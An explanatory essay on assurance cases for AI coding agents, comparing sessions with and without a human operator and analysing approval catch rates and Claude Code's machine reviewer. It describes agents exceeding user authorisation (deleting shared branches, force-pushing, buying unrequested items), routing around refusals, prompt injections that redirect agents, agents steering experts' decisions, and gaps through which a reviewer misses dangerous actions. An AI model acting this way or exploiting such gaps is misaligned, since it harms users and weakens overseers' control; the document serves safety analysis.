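# Assurance cases for AI agents with and without a human operator

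## What an assurance case is and what an operator adds to an agent session

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways write them, usually so that a regulator can check the reasoning behind a decision to operate something dangerous. Most of these industries call them "safety cases". *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra) uses "assurance case" as the wider term, covering any critical requirement. In writing on AI, the two terms mostly mean the same thing.

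AI developers began using assurance cases around 2024. They are harder to apply to an agent, which is a language model with software that lets it run commands, edit files and use other programs to carry out a task. Arguments that such an agent is safe often depend on a person at the keyboard who can refuse a command, see that something has gone wrong, or end the run. But agents also work overnight, on schedules and inside automated pipelines, where there may be no such person, and only some of the arguments still hold in those settings.

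### Claims, evidence, context and defeaters

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim states the property that has to hold. Evidence is whatever bears on the claim, such as test results, design analyses or operating records. The argument connects the two, usually by splitting a top claim into sub-claims until each is small enough for evidence to support directly. Authors tend to neglect the argument. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes cases with hundreds of pages of failure tables and very little explanation of how the tables bear on safety.

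An invented case for a coding agent might run to five lines:

1. Top claim: this version of the agent, with its file-editing and command-line tools, is acceptably safe for repairing failing tests in one code repository while a developer attends.
2. Context: the agent works on a copy of the repository that holds no passwords or keys, and no code leaves the copy without a separate review.
3. Sub-claim: no command reaches anything outside the copy. Evidence: the sandbox settings, and a log of trials in which commands tried to get out.
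4. Sub-claim: the developer refuses destructive commands inside the copy. Evidence: records of how developers answered dangerous requests that testers had planted.
5. Defeater of line 4: a developer who has approved forty harmless commands may approve the next one unread.

The argument from lines 3 and 4 to line 1 is that an agent can do damage either outside the copy or inside it. The sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, networks and systems an agent can reach, rules out damage outside, and the developer's refusals deal with damage inside. The argument is incomplete because the agent could also write a plausible repair with a security hole in it, and somebody could then ship that code in a product. Only the review in line 2 guards against this. Rushby gives an aircraft example of the same mistake. An engineer who shows that a component is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition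 between them has assumed that there are no other modes.

Each step gives good grounds for its claim but doesn't prove it. Rushby calls such steps inductive, as opposed to deductive steps, where the conclusion has to follow. Kelly includes the word "acceptably" in his definition because nobody can reach absolute safety, so whoever writes the case has to compare the system's risk with a level that people are willing to tolerate.

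Reviewers therefore look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. The defeater is that there may be unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. They trace defeaters to unachievable requirements, wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence, gaps in the stated context and unforeseen interactions. Whoever writes the case can add evidence, change the system, or narrow the claim, for example by excluding flights above a certain height. If none of these resolves the defeater, it stays in the case as a risk that somebody has assessed and openly accepted.

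A reviewer can also build defeaters into a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) wrote three against Google DeepMind's published case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing objectives its developers did not intend. In one, they object that DeepMind's paper relies on human oversight without specifying in operational terms what the oversight consists of. They also object that the paper compares the model with human employees, although an AI system can act faster and produce more output than people can realistically review. They add that human reviewers tire, hurry and trust machines too readily. These objections challenge DeepMind's argument but do not show that its oversight failed.

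### From nuclear plants to language models

The method developed largely in response to accidents. British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957, and a 1965 law required them. In other industries, regulators mostly wrote detailed rules, and a company demonstrated safety by showing that it had followed them. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that whoever creates a risk should be responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals instead of prescribing methods. Two years later, a chemical plant accident in Flixborough killed 28 people. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for the offshore industry.

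According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents in the UK then fell by more than 75% within a decade. It is hard to know how much of that fall was due to the safety cases. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the practice in six British industries, all of which were changing economically and technically at the same time. It points to a lack of evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

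Safety cases included documents before they included an explicit argument, which was added because of computers. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design whose shutdown system relied on computers, and engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into it. They solved this by requiring an argument that explained how the evidence met the goals. Rushby describes this requirement as the key innovation.

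A written case can also be worthless. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, calls it "an accident waiting to happen", with deeper causes in organisation and management. The aircraft had a safety case. In its manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, the British Military Aviation Authority now uses this one to illustrate common pitfalls. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when people fill in the document to confirm a decision they have already made.

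Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, raise that worry about AI. They date serious interest in cases for the most capable models to 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research topic, and they note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks. They object that AI researchers have mostly written arguments for the moment of release, saying that tests on the finished model found nothing bad, whereas in older industries a case accompanies a system from design to decommissioning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, add a problem that better timing would not solve. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and a supplier may update the model a product relies on without giving the product's owner any say.

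### How an agent session runs

A session begins when a person or a script supplies a task. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes what happens next in the company's coding agent, Codex. The model receives the task and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for an operation such as listing the files in a folder. The surrounding software, called the harness, carries out the operation and appends the output to the text the model has already received. From this longer text, the model produces another tool call or a final message. A final message ends the cycle and returns control to the user.

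Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the company's coding agent might handle the task "fix the failing tests". It might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. This cycle doesn't require a person between the task and the final message. A person can take part only where the harness allows it, and there are four common arrangements.

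With approval of each action, the harness shows an approval prompt before an action runs, and a person allows or refuses that action. Claude Code's manual mode does this for file edits and shell commands. With supervision, actions run without a prompt while a person watches and can interrupt; in Claude Code, the Escape key cancels the tool call in progress. With review of the finished work, the person looks only at the result. In the "like" button example in Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. In the remaining arrangement, no person is involved, and a script starts the run and other software uses the output.

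The value of reviewing an agent's actions afterwards depends on what someone can still undo. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so a reviewer can reverse the edits. Those copies don't cover changes to a remote database or a deployment to customers.

An attended session is one during which a person is available to approve, correct or stop actions. In an unattended session, nobody is available to answer or intervene. Approval and supervision both need an attended session, but review of the finished work can follow either kind, as when a developer reads in the morning what the agent wrote overnight in an unattended session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that people cannot approve every action in long runs, and lists AI-assisted oversight alongside approval, monitoring and batch review. One form of AI-assisted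 oversight is a machine reviewer, a model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver, but a session with only a machine reviewer is still unattended.

In headless mode, an agent runs from a script or pipeline and has no interface of its own for asking a person questions. This normally counts as the arrangement with no person, or as review of the finished work if somebody reads the output before it takes effect. OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* describes the Codex version for pipelines and scheduled jobs, where the user fixes the sandbox and approval settings beforehand.

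A headless run can still be attended. Anthropic's documentation for headless runs of Claude Code allows for a host program that receives and answers approval requests, and such a program could pass them to a person. Conversely, a session in an ordinary terminal window is unattended once the developer has left. For jobs where nobody can answer, Claude Code has a setting that denies any request still needing a person's approval, tells the model that nobody can give it, and lets the run continue. This is one way to fail closed, meaning to stop or refuse when a required check cannot be made.

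### Five things an operator may contribute

"Human in the loop" covers several different jobs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a person who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and that a person who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), an OpenAI white paper from December 2023, discusses the jobs one at a time. Five of them can serve as premises in an assurance case: stating what is wanted, approving actions, noticing trouble, stopping the run and being accountable for the result.

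A task described in plain language leaves out most details. Zhu and Cai's example is "Handle my travel", which doesn't specify a spending limit or whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. An operator who is present can fill such gaps as they come up, but only if the agent sends the operator a question, and a model may produce a confident guess instead.

Most people think of oversight as approval. The most important measure of approval is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a human or machine reviewer blocks; the miss rate is the share the reviewer lets through. An approver needs enough context to understand the action and enough time to think about it. Shavit and colleagues worry that approvers have too little of both when there are many requests, a problem usually called approval fatigue.

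Noticing covers everything that no prompt brought up. A developer may see the agent working in the wrong folder or spot a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In its risk report, an AI company may also count on its staff to notice problems. Noticing depends on a record that people can follow and on somebody following it, which gets difficult when an agent produces thousands of words per action. Offline monitoring, which means checking records after the agent has acted, can still reveal problems, but too late to prevent the action.

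To stop a run, a person needs a working control and has to use it in time. Even then, the stop may leave a task half finished. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that is halted while arranging a meeting for five people. It has already sent two invitations, so two people expect a meeting that may never take place. The stop also has to reach every sub-agent, meaning any agent that another agent has started and instructed.

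Making an operator accountable for the result does not directly block any of the agent's actions. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody has a reason to take care beforehand. This fails if nobody can trace the agent to its user, or if the blame falls on a person who could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

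These premises can fail one at a time. In another of Shavit and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user had stated a goal, could have cancelled the ticket, and would have to pay for it. But the harness required no approval for the purchase, and the user noticed only when it was too late for a refund. A case that lists "human oversight" as a single premise would hide which part gave way. Which contributions are available at all depends on the arrangement:

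| Arrangement | Stating what is wanted | Approving actions | Noticing trouble | Stopping the run | Answering for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Throughout | Before each action | At each prompt | By refusing or interrupting | Yes |
| Supervision | Throughout | No | While watching | By interrupting | Yes |
| Review of the finished work | Before the run, and again after it | Only the result | After the run | Too late | Yes |
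| No person | Before the run only | No | Only later, from records | Only by an automatic limit | Only if somebody accepted it beforehand |

### The same agent without its operator

"Context-free safety is impossible to argue", Kelly writes, and he invites the reader to try it with a house brick. In a wall it is safe enough; falling off a scaffold it is not. For AI systems, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim identify the model version, the tasks, the tools, the operating domain and the authority structure, and that the case state which changes call for fresh validation. Zhu and Cai put the same thought into a formula. What anyone evaluates is a configured system

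S = (M, H, E, U),

where M is the model, H the harness, E the environment in which it acts, and U the user or institution that delegates authority and may or may not remain available. Evidence about one S does not automatically carry over to another that shares its M.

Suppose the developer in the five-line case goes home and the agent keeps running with the same model and tools. Line 3 still holds, provided that the trials behind it never relied on a developer stepping in. Line 4 no longer holds, because nobody is there to refuse requests, and records of how attentive developers answered planted requests are not evidence about a run without developers. Line 5 no longer applies either, since it concerns the developer getting tired, but new defeaters replace it. If the harness allows requests that nobody answers, destructive commands run. If it refuses them, the agent may reach the same result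 by a route that needs no approval, a possibility that Shavit and colleagues raise about fixed restrictions in general.

The author could replace line 4 with a claim about something that works without a person, such as a machine reviewer with a known catch rate or a rule that refuses every command outside a short list. Or the author could narrow the top claim to tasks for which line 3 is enough. Either way, the new case needs its own evidence, and the old top claim does not apply because it specified an attending developer.

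In practice the harness often changes too. When a developer opens an unfamiliar project interactively, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. Anthropic's documentation warns that a headless run skips this question. Unless the user selects a stripped-down mode, the run executes commands that the project's settings attach to the session and connects to the servers the project lists, even if nobody has ever trusted the folder. A developer who moves a working setup from the terminal to a nightly job therefore changes H as well as U, and removes a check that the original case may never have mentioned.

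## Approval prompts in Claude Code: how much a present operator catches

The invented case for a coding agent cited records of how developers had answered dangerous requests that testers planted. Anthropic has run a very similar experiment. In August 2026 it made auto mode, a machine reviewer, the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one of the main reasons that people who approve actions one at a time catch very few of the dangerous ones. That would undermine any assurance case that relies on approval of each action.

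### One dangerous prompt in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. Auto mode also evaluated the same commands.

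The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, and the machine reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Chance could move the testers' rate by about two percentage points either way, so having too few testers wouldn't explain the figure if it is misleading.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands that came later in a session. They blocked about 17% of the early ones and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the machine's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, but each tester met only one dangerous prompt, so the figures compare different people and don't follow anyone as they tire. Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the prompts at random. If fast clickers also got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late group and account for some of the decline.

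Anthropic also reports how the two sets of answers overlapped. The machine blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked 6 that the machine allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Machine blocked | Machine allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the machine would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the machine alone (89.0%).

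People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the machine missed. They caught 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if the two reviewers had made their mistakes independently. Apparently the commands that the machine missed were also harder for people to catch. Multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards in an assurance case can therefore underestimate how many commands get past all of them. Here the multiplication predicts that about 100 commands would get past both reviewers, and 110 did. The gap would matter more if the human reviewer were better.

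The sum also assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way if a model had been checking the commands too. They might read a command even less carefully if they knew the model had already passed it, or more carefully if they saw only the few commands it was unsure about.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing to lose if they approved the deletion of files in a test environment, whereas a developer may lose a week's work, which ought to make the developer more careful. But the testers knew they were being assessed, which ought to have made them more careful, and it is unclear which effect is larger. Anthropic also describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, and a harmful command in real work may be much harder to recognise.

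Anthropic published this result in its announcement of the alternative it was promoting. The announcement doesn't report how many harmless commands each reviewer blocked. A reviewer that refused every command would score 100% on this test and be useless, so the 89% needs to be reported with that number. This matters less for the human figure, because there is little reason to suspect these testers of refusing too much.

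Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 for harm, using only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review and that came from accounts that had opted in to such use of their data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among those in auto mode, the share was 2.4%. These developers did have a stake in the code, but they had chosen their own modes and may have done so according to the work they were doing. Because the sessions already looked suspicious, the percentages don't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

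It is safest to apply the 13.6% figure only to people who have little at stake and are answering a stream of mostly harmless prompts. Experiments under other conditions have produced much higher figures.

### Reviewers who expected trouble

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

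Overreach is milder than a dangerous command, and participants might reasonably have welcomed some of it. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, the catch rate would be about 68%.

Other participants in Yan's experiment could set standing rules beforehand for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two thirds of the overreach that came back to them as prompts. If standing rules were used in place of an absent operator, only those set to "allow" or "never" would work, because nobody would be there to answer a prompt. Fewer than one in five of these participants' rules were set that way.

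A prompt may also omit information the reviewer needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a careful person reading this prompt would have no reason to refuse.

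The study tested four kinds of approval prompt on 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. With a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also gave the exact details of the operation, the share fell to 43.3%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done lowered it to 32.5%. The fourth prompt combined the facts in the log into one statement of what the action would cause, and participants approved 24.2%. This last drop could be due to chance, because its statistical interval includes zero.

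However, approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%, and the median decision took 33 seconds with the best prompt, compared with 16 seconds with the plainest. A developer who answered a hundred prompts a day at 33 seconds each would spend 55 minutes on them.

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and more than a third of the actions in Yan's were overreach. A reviewer who sees a bad request every second or third time has good reason to keep reading them. Claude Code's users see bad requests far less often, and Anthropic's testers saw only one. This difference in frequency probably explains much of the gap between 13.6% and 76%, although the tasks and participants also differed.

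### What developers do with their prompts

Claude Code's users accept 97% of approval prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users are clicking through by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for routine commands. The figure alone is very weak evidence of what share of dangerous commands users catch, because if one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts.

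Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so the people who answer its approval prompts do read and refuse some of what it proposes. Plans are written in ordinary language, and users can compare them with what they wanted. Rejecting a plan is closer to restating the task than to blocking a dangerous action, so the two support different premises in an assurance case.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar division when they surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

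Requiring approval or a warning before risky actions was the most common safeguard in the survey, used by 63% of respondents. Yet 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who read the agent's code carefully were about as likely to do this as the others (61% against 67%, a difference well within chance). Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents were more likely to do it than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Heavier users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the association remained.

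The survey can't supply a catch rate, because respondents were describing their own habits and because approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it is sensible. It does weaken an assurance case that relies on the agent's operators being experienced, reviewing code carefully and knowing the risks, since those qualities were not associated with closer attention to prompts. However, developers who inspected the line-by-line record of changes less often approved four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands, without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that the record may give them something concrete to check.

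Many actions never raise a prompt. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules permit any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts. An approver can refuse only the actions that raise a prompt, so a deployment's overall catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that do so multiplied by the share of those that the approver refuses. If a quarter of dangerous actions raised no prompt, a catch rate of 13.6% among prompted actions would fall to 10.2% overall.

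*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 accident reports about agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to problems with the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so we can't use the counts to tell how often approval works.

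### From approving to watching

There is also a more favourable explanation for this automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. New users let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in rather than approving every action.

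Part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who no longer get prompts have to interrupt to say anything. Even if the whole rise reflects closer watching, it doesn't show that watching prevents harm. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists.

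Claude Code most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to ask about a vague request. An operator who answers these questions may prevent many problems without refusing a command. A catch rate for dangerous commands doesn't measure what is lost when no operator is there to answer.

The agent may influence the answers more than it appears to. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts to use Claude Code for a realistic data analysis, ending in a recommendation to expand or discontinue a farm advice programme. The analysis involved four choices of method, each between two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent had to argue honestly. Participants, who didn't know about the coin flips, chose the agent's side 86% of the time,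 where chance would give 50%. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tests the assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report on the trial. Many participants therefore probably had no opinion to abandon. But participants who already held a view, and whose agent disagreed, switched in 60% of cases. The report also gives three reasons for caution: the researchers had told the agent to take sides, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject matter.

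Since both options were defensible, following the agent was never an error, and 86% is not a miss rate. In this trial, the agent's proposal and the expert's agreement were mostly one judgement, which matters to an author who wants to count them as two separate judgements in the proposal's favour. The author could not have learned this from the experts' own accounts.

### The arithmetic of removing an approver

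Suppose that an agent proposes D dangerous actions over some period, and that an approver with catch rate c is the only safeguard. Then cD of the actions are blocked and (1 − c)D get through. Without the approver, all D get through. The harm therefore rises by a factor of

D / ((1 − c)D) = 1 / (1 − c).

At a catch rate of 13.6% the factor is 1.16, so removing the approver means 16% more harm. At 90% it is 10.

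| Approver | Catch rate | Factor if the approver leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (Anthropic) | about 5% | 1.05 |
| Testers, all sessions (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Volunteers with a plain prompt (Hossain and colleagues) | 45.0% | 1.8 |
| Non-developers approving every action (Yan) | 59.6% | 2.5 |
| Volunteers with linked evidence (Hossain and colleagues) | 75.8% | 4.1 |
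| An approver who catches nine in ten | 90% | 10 |

The formula treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful. If approvers catch the worst ones more often, the factor for harm is larger than the factor for the number of actions. The survey by Wu and colleagues provides a hint of this, since respondents were least likely to let an agent read passwords and other secrets. The formula also assumes that the agent proposes the same actions with or without an approver and that a blocked action stays blocked.

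Where other safeguards exist, c has to be the catch rate for the actions that get past them. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught 6 of the 116 commands that the machine had allowed (5.2%). Without the person, 116 commands would get through instead of 110, or 1.05 times as many.

A small factor doesn't show that unattended sessions are safe. If people would tolerate one harmful action per 10,000 sessions and the agent proposes 20, an approver who catches 13.6% of them lets about 17 through. That is far above the limit, as are the 20 that go through without an approver. The factor of 1.16 shows that the approver adds little protection. If the agent instead proposed only 0.5 harmful actions per 10,000 sessions, both arrangements would be acceptable, thanks to the agent or its sandbox.

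An approver changes the outcome of an assurance case only if the agent's risk is above the tolerated level without them and below it with them. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the risk without approval can exceed that level by at most 16%, and hardly anyone can estimate an AI agent's risk that precisely. At 90%, the risk without approval can be up to ten times the tolerated level, so a claim about approval is worth making. However, the risk then rises tenfold when the operator is absent.

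### What a plant operator gets credit for

The 90% matches a common convention in process safety, the engineering field concerned with preventing accidents at chemical plants and refineries. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers list the safeguards between a fault and an accident and assign each a probability of failing when needed. A typical figure for an operator responding to an alarm is 0.1, or one failure in ten.

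The analyst should take that credit only if the alarm is clear and the operator has a trained response to it and enough time to carry it out. The fault that makes the response necessary must not also have disabled the alarm.

Anthropic's testers failed 86% of the time. Approval prompts have one advantage over alarms, which is that a command doesn't run until someone answers, whereas a fault in a plant continues. In other respects they compare badly. An alarm is supposed to mean that something is wrong, but an approval prompt usually appears when nothing is wrong, and it looks much the same when something is. Operators also normally have no trained response beyond reading the command and deciding. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, that long use of AI systems erodes the skills that overseers need. If they are right, a catch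 rate measured this year could overstate how much the same people would catch next year.

These results don't rule out that a human approver could deserve the credit given to a plant operator. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A developer who studies three important changes in a day may well review them better than one who clicks through sixty prompts, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test that kind of review. An author who wants to rely on it would have to insert dangerous changes among the real ones, at roughly their natural frequency, and count how many the developer refuses.

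## Claude Code auto mode: a model takes over the approvals

A model can check commands all night, and in Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers it blocked far more of the dangerous ones than people did. An assurance case for an unattended coding agent might therefore replace "the developer refuses destructive commands" with "a machine reviewer refuses them". The new claim holds only if dangerous actions reach the reviewer, the reviewer recognises them, and a refusal leaves things in an acceptable state when nobody is there to fix them.

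Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the feature as a middle path for developers who want to start a large task and walk away, and who might otherwise switch off every check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection has redirected it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the reviewing model to the first two because it had seen both in its own staff's sessions. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server.

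### Which actions reach the reviewer

Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary programs, since the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the review. Narrow rules, such as permission to run the project's tests, still apply. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits inside the project folder, except edits to protected files such as the agent's own settings. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.

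Anthropic exempts project edits because checking them would slow down routine coding, and because version control, which records every change to the code, lets somebody review them later. That safeguard depends on a person reviewing the edits before they take effect. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 simulated operations tasks. Of the agent's 253 attempted changes, 93 were project edits, and 51 of those went beyond what the user had authorised. A catch rate based only on the reviewing model's decisions leaves out such edits.

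The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material with written reasoning and makes the final decision. This second stage can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through.

### What the reviewer receives

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. Human approvers usually read the explanations and can be swayed by them, as the analysts in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's trial were.

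Anthropic also withholds the output of the agent's tools from the reviewer, because prompt injections come from web pages and files. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding explanations and tool output made the reviewer perform worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

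A separate scan checks incoming content before the agent reads it. If a page or file seems to contain a prompt injection, the scan adds a warning but doesn't withhold the content. To cause harm, the injection would have to influence the agent despite the scan, and the reviewer, which never receives the content, would have to approve the resulting action.

Anthropic describes checks on sub-agents at three points. The reviewer examines the assigned task before the sub-agent starts, because the sub-agent's instructions take the place of a user's message and would otherwise look authorised. Each of the sub-agent's actions then goes through the normal process. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer examines its work and report. If the reviewer objects at this point, Claude Code still delivers the report, with a warning at the top. Any harm the sub-agent did has already happened by then, and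 in an unattended session only the agent that started the sub-agent reads the warning.

### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Actions | Number | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
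| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. But it also lets through roughly ten in every hundred overeager actions that the first stage would have stopped, and these make up more than half of the final misses. Someone writing an assurance case for an unattended agent might prefer the first stage alone, even though it refuses about one harmless action in twelve.

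The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 overeager actions, about 9 of which were missed. The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%, so the catch rate c could be between about 70% and 91%. By the formula 1 / (1 − c), removing the reviewer would multiply the harm from such actions by roughly 3 to 11. Process engineers typically assume that a plant operator fails one time in ten, which is only just inside the interval for the miss rate.

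The interval accounts for chance but not for how Anthropic collected the actions. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set while designing the reviewer, to adjust the first stage and compare possible inputs. The true miss rate may therefore be somewhat higher than 17%. The 11% miss rate from the later experiment with testers doesn't replace this figure, because those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an overeager action usually looks like a reasonable next step.

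### Errors about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent might then force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, even though the user never mentioned overwriting anything. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

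The current rules are strict about what counts as user authorisation. According to Anthropic, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. An approval normally covers one action. The rule against sending data to outsiders applies whatever the user says.

Some of these errors occur because the user's request leaves out a restriction. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and two other products on the 128 tasks written by Ji and colleagues. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files, and the agent includes a colleague's. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13 of the 24 actions that exceeded the intended scope. Across the three products, 132 of 143 such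 actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. A reviewer can't enforce a restriction that nobody has written down, although it can refuse a destructive action when the request is vague.

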